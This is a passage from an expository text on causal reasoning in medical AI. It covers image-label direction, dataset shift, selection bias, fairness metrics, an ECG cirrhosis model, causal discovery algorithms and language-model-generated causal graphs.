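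In the severity table, treatment lowers the death rate by 7 percentage points if severity came before treatment and was the only confounder. If nurses instead recorded severity a day after treatment, the treatment itself had made patients worse, and nothing confounded the choice of treatment, then severity is a mediator. Adjusting for it would be a mistake, and the raw comparison correctly shows that treatment raises the death rate by 8.9 percentage points. In the model with the slips of paper, treatment has no effect. All three answers come from the same 1,000 records. A million more records would make the percentages more precise but wouldn't help anyone choose among the answers, because that choice depends on the causal graph.

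## Causal analysis of how medical datasets are made

The severity table was consistent with three different explanations because it did not show how its numbers were produced. Teams that build diagnostic models face the same difficulty with their training data. Before a set of scans and labels exists, people fall ill, some of them reach a hospital, a particular machine scans them, and somebody decides what to record. A causal graph of these events can justify steps such as giving some patients more weight, relabelling scans or collecting new ones.

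### The direction between image and label

Castro and colleagues use their image-editing test to find the direction of the causal arrow between image and label. The edit is an imagined intervention on the image, so the test directly applies the definition of a cause.

Predicting biopsy-confirmed melanoma from a photograph of the lesion is anticausal, because retouching the photograph would not change the biopsy result. Predicting a tumour outline from an MRI scan is causal, meaning that it predicts an effect from its cause. Clinicians planning radiotherapy trace the tumour by hand on the scan. If someone blurred the tumour's edge on the scan, they would draw a different line, but redrawing the line would not change the scan. A clinician who knows the tumour's grade may draw its border differently, which adds an arrow from disease to outline, but the outline is still an effect of the scan.

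Labels taken from radiology reports are harder to classify as causal or anticausal. The radiologist may have relied more on a blood test than on the scan, in which case editing the scan might not have changed the label. An experienced doctor's visual labels fail the test for an anticausal label, but they might serve as a stand-in for the disease if they almost always match the biopsy. Castro and colleagues don't think such cases always have a single correct answer, and they ask researchers to state which causal direction they assume.

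### What unlabelled scans can add

Expert labels are expensive, so a hospital may have a few hundred labelled scans and many thousands without labels. Semi-supervised learning uses both. It assumes that similar images tend to have the same label, so unlabelled images can help show the boundaries between clusters.

Whether unlabelled images can improve a model depends on whether the image causes the label or the disease causes the image. Castro and colleagues assume that the distribution of a cause carries no information about how it produces its effect. When clinicians outline tumours on MRI scans, the image causes the label, so extra scans without outlines should offer little to a model that learns to draw them. In melanoma diagnosis, the disease causes the image. Unlabelled photographs are then a mixture of healthy and diseased appearances, and their distribution may reveal where the two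 separate, which could help the model.

This prediction is theoretical, and in 2020 Castro and colleagues knew of no study that had systematically compared causal and anticausal imaging tasks. They acknowledged that unlabelled images might still make an imperfect model less erratic. They also cite a benchmark in which unlabelled images made classification worse when their class proportions differed from those of the labelled images. Data augmentation, which makes new examples by altering old ones, avoids the theoretical problem. For example, mirroring a scan and its outline together gives a new correct pair, whether the scan causes the outline or the outline causes the scan.

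### Where two datasets can differ

Dataset shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Castro and colleagues distinguish five kinds. In a causal graph that runs from disease to anatomy to scan, each kind is a change in one equation, and the equations that stay the same determine which corrections are valid.

| Shift | What differs | Example | Correction |
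|---|---|---|---|
| Population (causal tasks) | The mix of anatomies | Older patients | Often none; otherwise weight the training images to resemble the new ones |
| Annotation (causal tasks) | How people label a given image | Trainees instead of senior radiologists | Recalibrate the labels or relabel the images |
| Prevalence (anticausal tasks) | How common the disease is | A study with equal numbers of ill and healthy people | Weight each class by its frequency in the new setting |
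| Manifestation (anticausal tasks) | How the disease alters the body | Patients at a later stage of disease | None without strong assumptions |
| Acquisition (either) | How anatomy produces an image | A weaker MRI magnet | Align the scans and standardize their intensity, or learn features that both scanners share |

Population shift is the mildest form of dataset shift. If clinicians would outline a given scan the same way regardless of where the patient came from, the relationship the model learned between scans and outlines still holds, provided the training scans covered the range of patients it will be used on. With annotation shift, the model has learned to predict the wrong target, and reweighting the images cannot correct this.

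Real datasets usually combine several shifts. Castro and colleagues describe a prostate model trained on high-resolution scans of younger men and then used on other patients' scans from ordinary scanners. Because age and image quality both differ between the two settings, a model could mistake image quality for a sign of cancer risk. Corrections can also interfere with one another. Methods that make two hospitals' images statistically alike may do harm when one hospital has more disease, because some of the differences they remove are signs of the disease.

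### Selection bias

A dataset may misrepresent the population its patients come from because of how they were selected. If selection depends only on the image, the relation between image and label stays the same. For example, dermatologists biopsy only lesions that look suspicious, so a biopsy dataset contains too many of them. But among lesions that look identical, the share that are melanoma should be the same inside and outside the dataset. If selection depends only on the disease, it acts like a prevalence shift. Engineers can cause this by balancing the classes before training.

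When selection into a dataset depends on two variables at once, selection is a collider, and its effect is much harder to undo. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts which heart-failure patients will return to hospital. In it, asthma and heart failure are independent in the general population, but both lead to admission. A specialized hospital with strict admission rules supplies the training data, and a community hospital with looser rules will use the model.

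Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of people with heart failure have it severely, whether or not they have asthma. The strict hospital admits all the severe cases, half of the mild cases with asthma and a tenth of the mild cases without it. Among its inpatients, 33% of those with asthma have severe heart failure, compared with 71% of those without it. A model trained on these inpatients would predict a lower risk of severe heart failure for patients with asthma, as if asthma were protective.

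Butler and colleagues propose weighting each patient by 1 / P(admitted | asthma, heart failure). A mild case without asthma then counts ten times, and the rate of severe heart failure returns to 20% in both groups. They note that estimating the weights requires data on people the hospital did not admit.

For a readmission model, this weighting overcorrects, because the model makes predictions only about patients a hospital has already admitted. If the community hospital admits 80% of mild cases with asthma and 40% of mild cases without it, 24% of its inpatients with asthma have severe heart failure, compared with 38% of its other inpatients. The model should reflect this difference, which is real among those inpatients. The right weight is the patient's chance of admission at the new hospital divided by their chance at the old one, which requires knowing both admission policies.

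### The electrocardiogram model for cirrhosis

Prevalence shift and manifestation shift both matter for a model that detects cirrhosis (advanced scarring of the liver) from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Ahn, Attia and colleagues trained the model on records from the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group (*Development of the AI-Cirrhosis-ECG (ACE) Score*, 2022). The 5,212 patients with cirrhosis had all had an ECG in the week before a liver transplant. The 20,728 controls had no liver disease and were similar in age and sex. On patients held back for testing, the model had an AUC of 0.908. It detected 84.9% of the cirrhosis cases and correctly classified 83.2% of the controls as not having cirrhosis.

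The task is anticausal because editing an ECG would not have changed who needed a transplant. The researchers chose about four controls for each patient, so 20% of the test group had cirrhosis. At that prevalence, 56% of the model's positive results were correct. EMJ's *AI ECG Screening Improves Liver Cirrhosis Detection* reports that 2–5% of the general population has advanced chronic liver disease. If 2% of the people screened had cirrhosis and the model's error rates stayed the same, only 9% of its positive results would be correct.

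The error rates stay the same only if cirrhosis affects the ECG the same way in both groups, which is doubtful. Late cirrhosis can fill the abdomen with fluid, a condition called ascites. *Non-Causal Inference*, a blog post by a group that works on medical AI, argues that this fluid dampens the heart's electrical signal. The group trained its own ECG model for cirrhosis and found that it performed much worse on patients without an ascites diagnosis. A model trained to detect ascites was at least as good at finding cirrhosis. *Non-Causal Inference* gives no figures, and the group did not run this test on the Mayo model.

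Published results support part of this account. In *A deep learning phenome wide association study of the electrocardiogram*, Hughes, Theurer and colleagues (2025) trained networks to detect 1,243 conditions, using 954,817 ECGs from Stanford and 1,346,791 from Cedars-Sinai. The ascites detector could also detect chronic liver disease, and vice versa, with a loss of at most 0.05 in AUC, although only 35% of the ECGs linked to ascites were also linked to chronic liver disease. The researchers then built an ascites model using only heart rate and the height of the main spike in one chest lead. Its AUC was 0.75 for ascites but only 0.66 for liver disease, so these simple signs of fluid don't account for everything the larger network detects.

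Other evidence suggests that the Mayo model detects something besides ascites. Ahn and colleagues tested it on 843 people with cirrhosis who had no recorded ascites, internal bleeding or confusion from liver failure. The model classified most of them as having cirrhosis, compared with about 17% of the controls, though their scores were lower than the transplant patients'. The transplant patients' scores also fell sharply after surgery, but a new liver can clear up ascites too, so the drop doesn't show whether the model was detecting ascites or something else.

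A later randomized trial assigned 98 primary care teams, with 15,596 adult patients, either to receive the results of an ECG model or to give usual care. According to the Mayo Clinic, the model led to twice as many diagnoses of advanced chronic liver disease in patients without symptoms. This is evidence that using the model finds hidden disease. It is weaker evidence about which signal the model relies on, because extra liver tests would uncover some cases even if doctors chose the patients at random.

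Ascites is a mediator here, since cirrhosis causes ascites and ascites alters the ECG. Matching patients on other illnesses therefore cannot show whether the model relies on ascites. Ahn and colleagues matched on five, including diabetes and heart disease, and the AUC barely changed, at 0.893. The ascites signal is real evidence of cirrhosis, so it would not make sense to remove it as if it were a confounder. But a model trained on late disease may miss early disease, which screening is meant to find. The remedy is to train it on more patients with early disease.

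### Disparities between patient groups

A model can also learn differences between groups of patients. In *No Fair Lunch*, Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023) divide an image into features that the disease causes and features that reveal a patient's group, such as age, sex or race. They call a dataset unbiased if, once the disease features are known, the group features add no information about the label. Three kinds of path from group to label break this condition, and each may be legitimate or not.

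| Disparity | What differs between groups | Legitimate example | Unfair example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | How common the disease is | Alzheimer's disease is more common in old age | Unequal access to care distorts how common skin cancer appears |
| Presentation | How the disease looks | Breast density differs between men and women | One region refers patients for ultrasound later than another |
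| Annotation | How people or software label the same signs | Doctors consider age when diagnosing osteoporosis | Software extracts labels less accurately from Spanish reports than from English ones |

Jones and colleagues suggest imagining the model used in an unbiased setting and asking whether the path would still exist there. The model should use the path if it would, but otherwise the path is probably unfair and the team should remove its influence. This makes fairness a problem of dataset shift in which the new data may be hypothetical.

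The two prevalence examples can produce exactly the same data. An invented dataset has two groups of 1,000 patients, with 300 ill in group A and 100 ill in group B. In both groups, an ambiguous appearance occurs in 30% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones.

| | Ill, with the appearance | Healthy, with the appearance | Chance of illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 90 | 70 | 56% |
| Group B | 30 | 90 | 25% |

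If the groups are older and younger people and the disease is Alzheimer's, 56% and 25% are the right answers, because age will still be a risk factor in the clinic. A model that could not use age would give everyone with this appearance the pooled figure of 43%, which is too low for older people and too high for younger people. If the model cannot infer a patient's age well enough from the scan, the team may need to supply it separately.

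Now suppose that the groups are racial groups and the disease is skin cancer. In both groups, 10% of people with such lesions actually have cancer, but group A has poor access to dermatologists, and only 700 of its 2,700 healthy people reached the clinic. The absence of the other 2,000 makes cancer look three times as common in group A as it is. With equal access, the right answer would be 25% for both groups, so the model's 56% would lead to overdiagnosis. Weighting each healthy patient in group A by 2,700/700 (about 3.9) restores the 25%, provided the missing people's lesions looked like those of the healthy patients who came. Removing race from the model's inputs would give both groups the same wrong answer, 43%.

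Applying the skin-cancer correction to the Alzheimer's data would make a correct model worse. Nothing in the table indicates which correction to use.

The remedies are weaker for the other two disparities. When a disease looks different because of unequal referral, Jones and colleagues know of no general fix except better data. When the labels themselves are unfair, correcting them requires strong assumptions about how they went wrong, and researchers may have to relabel the data under one consistent policy.

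### Why fairness metrics need causal assumptions

Each fairness metric is suitable only if the dataset arose in a certain way, so none is a neutral way to settle such questions. Demographic parity requires a model to flag the same share of every group. In the invented dataset, a model that made no mistakes would fail this test because it would flag 30% of group A and 10% of group B. That failure is irrelevant if the difference comes from age. If the difference comes from unequal access to care, demographic parity is more informative, because a perfect model would flag equal shares in a population where everyone could see a dermatologist.

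Equal opportunity, another common metric, requires the model to detect the same share of ill patients in each group. The perfect model passes, but this metric relies on the labels. If doctors recorded a quarter of the ill patients in one group as healthy, a model that reproduced the records exactly would appear to detect all the ill patients in both groups while missing a quarter of them in one. A disease may also present differently in one group and be harder to see there, so a gap in accuracy doesn't prove that the model is at fault.

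Jones and colleagues argue more generally that rival causal models can fit any training dataset equally well, so someone can always construct one that makes a given metric or correction appropriate and another that makes it inappropriate. Anyone who corrects a dataset therefore assumes a causal structure and makes an ethical judgment about which causal paths to keep. They recommend stating the assumption and the judgment openly, and asking a medical ethicist about the judgment. Their scheme covers one path at a time, but real datasets may contain several, some fair and some unfair. They knew of no image-analysis method that handled fair and unfair paths together.

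### Testing the predictions

Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, examine a popular correction called fair representation learning, which trains a model to discard whatever identifies a patient's group. They prove that it cannot both achieve something and do no harm if the model's training data and the data it meets in use have the same distribution. The argument is short:

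1. Discarding group information changes something only if an ordinary model would have used it. An ordinary model uses it only when it helps to predict the labels in the training data.
2. Discarding it is harmless only if it does not help to predict the labels in the data that the model meets in use.
3. If the two sets of data have the same distribution, these conditions contradict each other.

The proof assumes, as an idealization, that an ordinary model learns exactly what is relevant to the label. It may explain why fair representations showed no consistent advantage in several earlier benchmarks, which tested models on data like their training data.

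How much a dataset's bias matters also depends on how easily a model can tell the groups apart. Jones and Glocker measured this by training classifiers to predict patients' groups in eleven combinations of dataset and characteristic. The AUC ranged from 0.642 for sex in retinal photographs to 0.986 for sex in one chest X-ray dataset. The classifiers predicted age, race and sex from chest X-rays with an AUC above 0.9.

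They then created an annotation disparity by relabelling a random 25% of the ill patients in one group as healthy. For each of the eleven combinations, they trained ten disease models on the altered labels and ten on the original ones, and tested them all on correct labels. The false labels caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy where the groups were hard to tell apart (an AUC below 0.9). Where the groups were easier to tell apart, the underdiagnosed group lost more accuracy, while the other group was mostly unaffected.

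The reason is that a model's prediction is an average of the predictions for each group, weighted by how likely the patient is to belong to it:

P(label | image) = Σ P(label | image, group) × P(group | image)

Suppose that 60% of patients with a certain scan are ill, but only 45% of such patients in the underdiagnosed group are labelled ill. A model that recognizes the group predicts a 45% chance of illness for these patients and classifies them as healthy. If a model can't distinguish them from an equally large, correctly labelled group, the correct labels raise its prediction to 52.5% for everyone, so it classifies them all as ill, which is the better guess.

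Jones and Glocker also compared fair representation learning with ordinary training when the training data were biased and the test data were not. For each method and each of the eleven combinations, they averaged nine runs covering all three disparities. Fair representations improved accuracy for the disadvantaged group and maintained it for the other when the groups were easy to tell apart, but substantially reduced it for both when they were hard to tell apart. The results also varied widely between the three disparities, as the causal account predicts, though Jones and Glocker call this only initial evidence. Researchers created the biases in these experiments, so they knew the right graph in advance, whereas a hospital would not.

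How easily models can tell groups apart may itself be a product of the dataset. *Non-Causal Inference* suggests that models which identify race from chest X-rays may partly be detecting illness and age, because Black patients in large American hospital databases tend to be sicker and older. Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, investigated such effects by varying the confounders while training models to predict age, race and sex from heart ultrasound. They used 433,469 videos from Cedars-Sinai and 99,909 from Stanford. If differences in illness explain part of a model's ability to identify race, that ability could change at a hospital where the groups are equally ill, which would also change the case for fair representation learning.

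### Designing a model for several hospitals

Butler and colleagues propose a framework for use before a model is deployed at a new hospital. They begin with an imaginary sepsis model that fails at a second hospital. The vital signs there have a different distribution, so engineers reweight the training patients to match, but this barely helps. The model fails because the second hospital uses different monitors, which give different readings for the same patient, so the remedy is to calibrate the monitors. A statistical description of the shift would not have shown whether the patients or the equipment had changed.

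Definitions can change too. The 2016 criteria for sepsis replaced signs of inflammation with signs of organ failure, so the same word in older and newer records refers to different patients. COVID-19 had no diagnosis code of its own until April 2020, and hospitals recorded earlier cases as pneumonia or respiratory distress.

The framework has four stages, which a team may need to repeat:

1. **Define the problem.** Choose what to predict, from which inputs, and in which hospitals.
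2. **Describe the causes.** Draw a causal graph, adding a node for the hospital with an arrow to every variable whose mechanism differs between sites.
3. **Check feasibility.** Find out whether enough stable variables remain, and whether the hospital has the data, money and permission to update the model after installation.
4. **Choose a method.** Drop unstable inputs, reweight patients, train on several hospitals at once, or adapt the model at the new site.

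In one case, Butler and colleagues consider a model that predicts whether a patient's dementia will be severe in two years. The model could use a blood or spinal-fluid marker and whether the patient takes donepezil, a drug for the symptoms of Alzheimer's disease. Some clinics prescribe donepezil only when symptoms are advanced, so a model trained there learns to treat a prescription as a sign that severe dementia is near. At a clinic that prescribes it early, the model would raise false alarms. The causal graph has an arrow from the clinic to the prescription but none from the clinic to the marker. Butler and colleagues would therefore leave the prescription out of the model, or reweight it if they had data from the new clinic beforehand.

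Some dermatologists draw on the skin around lesions that worry them, and a model trained to detect melanoma can learn to recognize the ink. Cleaning the photographs or generating versions without ink prevents this. Training on images from several clinics with different marking habits may also prevent it. The team then has to check that the lesion itself contains enough information for a useful prediction.

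These cases are worked examples, and Butler and colleagues do not claim that a graph will always give the best model. Real graphs are often incomplete, and some changes, such as new staffing arrangements or professional habits, may be hard to draw. An unstable input can also be worth keeping. If prescribing habits differ only slightly between two clinics, a dementia model that includes donepezil may still outperform one without it. The arrow from clinic to prescription shows that the model could perform worse at a new clinic, but not how much worse, so Butler and colleagues suggest testing how sensitive the model is to a change in prescribing.

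## Where clinical causal graphs come from and how they are checked

Each correction in the previous section relied on an existing causal graph. Causal graphs of clinical data come from expert judgment, published evidence, language models, and algorithms that learn structure from records. Teams often combine these sources. *Causal insights into gestational diabetes mellitus*, for example, started from clinical expertise, a literature review, and arrows that GPT-4 proposed from the variables' names alone.

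### Experts and published evidence

To draw a graph by hand, a team starts with the treatment and the outcome and adds every common cause it can think of, including ones the hospital never recorded. For each pair of variables, it then asks whether changing one would directly change the other. The team can rule out some arrows by timing, since this year's drug cannot have caused last year's stroke, but it has to use medical knowledge to decide the rest. Leaving an arrow out is a stronger claim than including it, so a team that is unsure about an arrow should usually include it.

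ESC-DAG is a protocol for building a causal graph, which health researchers usually call a directed acyclic graph (DAG), from published studies. Researchers first map each study's exposure, outcome and control variables onto a small graph. They then judge each arrow against criteria such as timing and plausibility, and merge the small graphs into one. *Directed acyclic graphs in perioperative observational research* looked for these steps in 19 studies of surgical patients. None showed evidence of the mapping stage, although 15 met more than half of the requirements for judging arrows and starting to merge them.

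Researchers also depart from their own graphs. According to *How to develop causal directed acyclic graphs for observational health research*, a 2021 review by Tennant and colleagues found that many studies did not report which variables needed adjustment according to their graph, and that some added variables to that set or dropped variables from it. Tennant and colleagues suspected that the researchers lacked confidence or feared criticism.

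The habit persists in leading journals. *Construction and Application of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Leading Medical Journals* (Deng and Du, 2026) examined 72 graphs from 66 studies in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *The Lancet*, *JAMA* and *The BMJ*.

| Finding | Graphs, out of 72 |
|---|---|
| Researchers said they drew the graph at the design stage | 26 |
| They cited published evidence for the arrows | 11 |
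| They mentioned evidence but cited none | 11 |
| They reported consulting experts | 11 |
| The graph included a collider | 3 |
| The analysis adjusted for different variables than the graph implied | 39 |

In 19 cases, the analysis left out a confounder shown in the graph, usually because the data were missing. In 23, it adjusted for an extra variable, most often one that the graph showed was not a confounder. Deng and Du did not measure how much these discrepancies changed the results.

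Adjusting for extra variables can bias an estimate, and large databases contain many variables that an analyst could wrongly include. Yoo and Ioannidis (2026), in *Addressing threats to validity in large dataset research*, give the example of air pollution and asthma. An analyst might wrongly adjust for inflammation, which is a mediator, or for how often people visit a clinic, which is a collider if pollution and unrecorded poor health both lead to visits. Analysts with hundreds of variables often let software choose which to adjust for, but common selection methods favour variables that predict the outcome, and a mediator may predict it better than a confounder does.

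Yoo and Ioannidis also simulated data with a true effect of 2.05. The unadjusted estimate was 2.8, and adjusting for the main confounder lowered it to about 2.4. Adding four more variables barely changed the estimate but widened its confidence interval. They accept that several graphs may be defensible for the same data and suggest comparing the estimates under each. They want researchers to say so if nobody can draw an informative graph.

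### How an algorithm learns a graph

Causal discovery algorithms search for the patterns of association that a graph would produce. Suppose that insomnia affects 80% of a clinic's patients with depression and 20% of the others. Chronic pain affects 80% of patients with insomnia and 20% of the others, whether or not they are depressed. Depression and pain are then associated, since 68% of depressed patients have pain, compared with 32% of the rest. The association disappears when patients with insomnia and patients without it are examined separately.

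The graph depression → insomnia → pain predicts this pattern, but so do pain → insomnia → depression and a graph in which insomnia causes both of the others. With A for depression, B for insomnia and C for pain, Bayes' rule gives

P(A) P(B | A) P(C | B) = P(C) P(B | C) P(A | B) = P(B) P(A | B) P(C | B)

Graphs that imply the same independences are called equivalent. These three fit the records equally well, yet they make different predictions about a treatment that cures everyone's insomnia:

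| Graph | Depression after treatment | Pain after treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Depression → insomnia → pain | 50% | 20% |
| Pain → insomnia → depression | 20% | 50% |
| Depression ← insomnia → pain | 20% | 20% |

A collider leaves a different pattern. If depression and pain were separate causes of insomnia, they would be unrelated in the clinic as a whole and associated among patients with insomnia. The PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, makes use of this difference:

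1. Join every pair of variables.
2. Remove the link between two variables if they are independent, either outright or among patients who are alike on some set of other variables.
3. Find each chain A – B – C whose ends have no link. If making A and C independent did not require holding B fixed, B is a collider, so point both arrows at it.
4. Orient any other link for which one direction would create a cycle or a collider that step 3 excluded.

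For the clinic's records, PC would return depression – insomnia – pain with no arrowheads at all.

Other algorithms score whole graphs by how well they fit the data, with a penalty for complexity. Batool, Qiu and colleagues (2026) note in *Schema-Guided LLM Verification and Conflict Resolution* that these algorithms cannot distinguish equivalent graphs either. Some methods make stronger assumptions, for instance that an effect is a function of its cause plus noise independent of that cause. They can then sometimes infer the direction of causation from the data, but not if every relationship is linear and the noise is normally distributed.

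PC also assumes that effects do not cancel out. In the pneumonia records, asthma raised the risk of death directly and lowered it through intensive care. If the two effects had been exactly equal in size, asthma and death would have looked unrelated, and PC would have wrongly removed the edge between them.

### What hospital records do to the method

PC assumes that the data include every common cause of any two variables. If an unrecorded gene contributed to both depression and pain, the two would remain associated among patients with insomnia, and PC would keep a false direct link between them. Fast causal inference (FCI), a related algorithm, allows for hidden common causes. Its output marks links that a hidden common cause might explain, so it has fewer definite arrows.

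Recording errors have a similar effect. Suppose the true graph is depression → insomnia → pain, but the insomnia entry is wrong for 20% of patients. Among those recorded as having insomnia, 76% of the depressed patients have pain, compared with 50% of the others. An algorithm would infer from this difference that depression directly affects pain, and a larger dataset would make the mistake look more certain.

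Researchers have to fill gaps in clinical records with estimated values. *A tutorial on discovering and quantifying the effect of latent causal sources* (Barbero-Mota, Strobl and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline that draws smooth curves between a patient's test results, so that every variable has a value on every day. A patient who never had a test gets the population median, and a patient whose record never mentions a drug is assumed not to take it. These choices are reasonable, but doctors order tests for people who look ill, so the untested patients are not a random sample. Using only patients with complete records doesn't solve this problem, because the decision to order a test can be a collider. The curves also use later test results to fill in earlier days, so a drug's effect can appear to begin before the patient took the drug.

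The pipeline looks for independent hidden sources behind the records without building a causal graph. In patients with lung disease, it recovered 92% of the established causes of lung cancer. In a study of lupus, one source that helped predict the disease was a billing code for a rare eye condition. Doctors use the code to justify eye screening for people on long-term hydroxychloroquine, a lupus drug, so it reflects treatment rather than a cause of lupus. Barbero-Mota and colleagues say that evaluating discovery results is an unsolved problem. Checking against medical knowledge can confirm known causes but cannot validate new ones.

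Even the order of a dataset's columns can change the graph an algorithm learns, according to Zahoor, Liò and colleagues (2026) in *Integrating probabilistic trees and causal networks for clinical and epidemiological data*. They learn several graphs under different conditions and keep the arrows that recur.

*Causal Discovery in Observational Medical Research* (2026) reviews how medical researchers use these algorithms. It screened 2,296 publications and included 72. Of these, 38 used methods based on independence tests and 19 used score-based methods, with some overlap. Ten studies used FCI and nine used PC. Thirty-two reported unmeasured confounding as a problem.

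Fifty of the 72 studies reported no validation of their graph. Some of the other 22 used more than one check. Ten had experts review the graph, seven tested whether it stayed the same when they varied the data or the analysis, six used a statistical check, and four tried an independent dataset. Gururaghavendran and Murray made an unusually good check in a study of cardiovascular deaths. They compared algorithms' results with a known answer, that a placebo has no effect, and the algorithms did better with expert guidance. Only one of the 72 studies set out to develop a tool for clinical decisions, and Yoo and Ioannidis say that researchers have rarely applied causal discovery successfully.

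### Graphs from language models

Medical text contains much information that a table of records does not, including the direction of effects. The usual way to build a causal graph from this information is to give a language model two variables with short descriptions, ask whether either directly causes the other, repeat this for every pair, and combine the answers.

*Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models for Causal Discovery in Cerebral Palsy* (Batool, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested this against two expert-drawn graphs for children with cerebral palsy. One has 30 arrows and concerns the energy the children use in walking, and the other has 16 and concerns their gait after surgery. In some runs the model also received summaries from a collection of more than 2,500 papers, retrieved with a method called RAPTOR. The counts below are calculated from the published precision and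 recall.

| Method | Walking energy: correct arrows | Walking energy: wrong arrows | Gait: correct arrows | Gait: wrong arrows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC, from patient data | 4 of 30 | 11 | 3 of 16 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, descriptions only | 17 of 30 | 15 | 15 of 16 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash with RAPTOR | 29 of 30 | 11 | 13 of 16 | 13 |

Using the literature raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.548 to 0.828 for the walking energy graph but lowered it from 0.714 to 0.619 for the gait graph. The language model scored much higher than PC on both graphs, although counting arrows puts PC at a disadvantage because PC leaves some links undirected.

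The researchers kept the two papers containing the expert graphs out of the collection, but the papers might have been in the model's training data. In their other study, they checked for this by giving a model a dataset's name and paper title and asking it to list the variables. One popular benchmark looked contaminated. They acknowledge that a model that fails to list the variables may still have learned the causal relations indirectly.

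Language models are better at identifying the direction of a causal arrow than at judging whether the arrow exists. In *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026), a model tested on benchmark networks was right about direction 93.3% of the time but about existence only 66.4% of the time. Most errors come from mistaking related variables for direct causes. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) tested 12 models on six graphs. They wrongly accepted 40.0% of the arrows that skipped a mediator and 36.0% of those that pointed backwards, compared with 28.2% of other false arrows. In more than 80% of the first two kinds of error, the model's stated confidence was at least 80%. In *CausalNHANES* (Gao, Lin and Hu, 2026), every model tested failed on questions whose correct answer was "no causal relationship".

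*Causal Modeling of Adverse Pregnancy Outcomes via Adaptive LLM Proposals* (2026) argues that in medicine a missing arrow does more harm than a surplus one. When an algorithm pruned a language model's pregnancy graph to fit the data, errors in the graph's causal conclusions rose by 138%. That seems right for surplus arrows that only make the analysis more cautious. A reversed arrow is worse, because it can make a mediator look like a confounder, and an analyst would then adjust for it.

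All these scores measure agreement with a reference graph, which may itself be disputed. For *InsightFlow* (2026), clinicians and a language model drew graphs of 46 therapy sessions. The model's graphs had more arrows for their size than the clinicians' graphs, but the clinicians agreed only modestly with one another.

Better procedures may help, and so might stronger models, since some of those tested were old or small. *Expert-Guided g-computation with Large Language Models for Estimating Causal Effects on Timings* (2026) uses five steps to draw a graph of each patient's hospital stay, because a single prompt had proved accurate only for graphs of up to five variables. The model reasons about the chart in prose, lays out the events and their links on a timeline, and then encodes the graph. In Batool and colleagues' method, arrows on which a language model and a discovery algorithm agree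 go straight into the graph, while the others need a good combined score for plausibility and fit to patient data. *DAGForge* (Sheu, Steigman and colleagues, 2026) attaches literature to each proposed arrow so that an expert can review it. That review matters because in *Can Contemporary Large Language Models Provide the Domain Knowledge Needed* (Aziz and Brookhart, 2025), GPT-4o and GPT-o1 frequently invented their sources and systematically left out race when drawing graphs for a hypothetical statin study.

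### DoAtlas-1

*DoAtlas-1* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compiles a much larger graph from 1,445 effects in 754 studies of heart disease, diabetes and metabolic disorders. Each entry gives the population, the comparison, the outcome, the time span and the measure of effect. The software converts effects to common scales, groups those that address the same question and flags conflicts, which it found in 42 of 1,110 groups. A doctor can ask about dapagliflozin and heart failure and get a hazard ratio of 0.73, with its confidence interval and source.

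The resulting graph is closer to an index of treatment effects than to an SCM's graph. Of its 1,113 nodes, 362 appear only as interventions and 705 only as outcomes, and it splits into 176 unconnected pieces. An intervention with no causes in the graph has no back-door paths in it, so the graph cannot help an analyst decide what to adjust for. Its arrows also mix direct effects with effects through mediators.

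Li and colleagues compared the fields of 933 entries with structured summaries of the studies and found that between 92.7% (population) and 100% (outcome) were correct. Three epidemiologists reviewed 200 entries and judged that 98.5% kept their meaning. This is good evidence that the system copies results accurately, but any confounding in a study's estimate carries over into the entry.

The system could also answer 80.5% of a set of test queries, which shows that it usually held a matching entry. Some of these queries are labeled "counterfactual". The published example, about switching from normal to short sleep, returns an odds ratio for coronary disease among adults in general rather than a counterfactual about a particular patient.

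Finally, they compared published effects with data from the Human Phenotype Project, a cohort of 10,000 people. Every effect they could check had the same direction in the cohort, and the method produced no false positives. The paper gives the share of effects they could check as 62.5% in one place and 80.5% in another. This comparison is the most informative check, but the cohort is observational and may share the confounding of the studies being tested. It also lacks much of what the trials measured. One listed mismatch is that abrocitinib, an eczema drug, raised the response rate by 22.1 percentage points compared with placebo but lowered it by 3.5 points compared with dupilumab, another drug. Those results do not conflict, because the drug was compared with different treatments, and the cohort had no data on the drug or the outcome.

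### What can refute a graph

Every missing arrow in a graph implies an independence that the data could contradict. In the six-variable graph in the first section, arrows join ten of the 15 pairs of variables. Age and the radiologist's label are one of the five unjoined pairs, so among patients with the same scan, age should make no difference to the label. Suppose that among 400 patients whose scans look alike, radiologists label 60 of the 200 older patients as diseased but only 40 of the 200 younger ones. Chance would produce a gap this large only about 2% of the time, so the graph is probably wrong.

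The failed test does not show how to repair the graph. Radiologists may be taking age into account, or the scans may differ in ways that the researchers' comparison missed. An analyst who runs all five tests at the usual 5% threshold also has about a 23% chance of at least one false alarm, if the tests are independent. Four of the five tests require a record of disease severity, so an analyst without one can run only the test of age and label.

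Tests can sometimes expose a hidden confounder. Suppose doctors notice frailty but don't record it, and treat frail patients more intensively. A treated patient labeled "healthy" is then more likely to be frail, because something other than the label must have prompted the treatment. Among treated patients of the same age and severity, the label would therefore help predict death, although the graph implies that it should not.

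The severity graph cannot be tested this way because severity, treatment and death are all joined to one another, which leaves no implied independence to check. Larger graphs usually have some missing arrows. The two expert graphs for cerebral palsy leave 25 and 12 pairs of variables unjoined, and the independences they imply were tested against patient data. Passing such a test supports the missing arrows, but a small study can miss a real dependence, and any other graph that implies the same independences would also pass.

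For the same reason, neither accurate predictions nor stable results across repeated runs of an algorithm can show which of several equivalent graphs is correct. Experts or a language model may be used to choose one, but that choice draws on information from outside the records, and the causal hierarchy theorem says that some outside information is necessary. An experiment can decide between the graphs. If an insomnia treatment relieved patients' pain in a trial but left their depression unchanged, the result would count against two of the three graphs that fit the clinic's records equally well.

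## Counterfactual diagnosis tested on written patient cases

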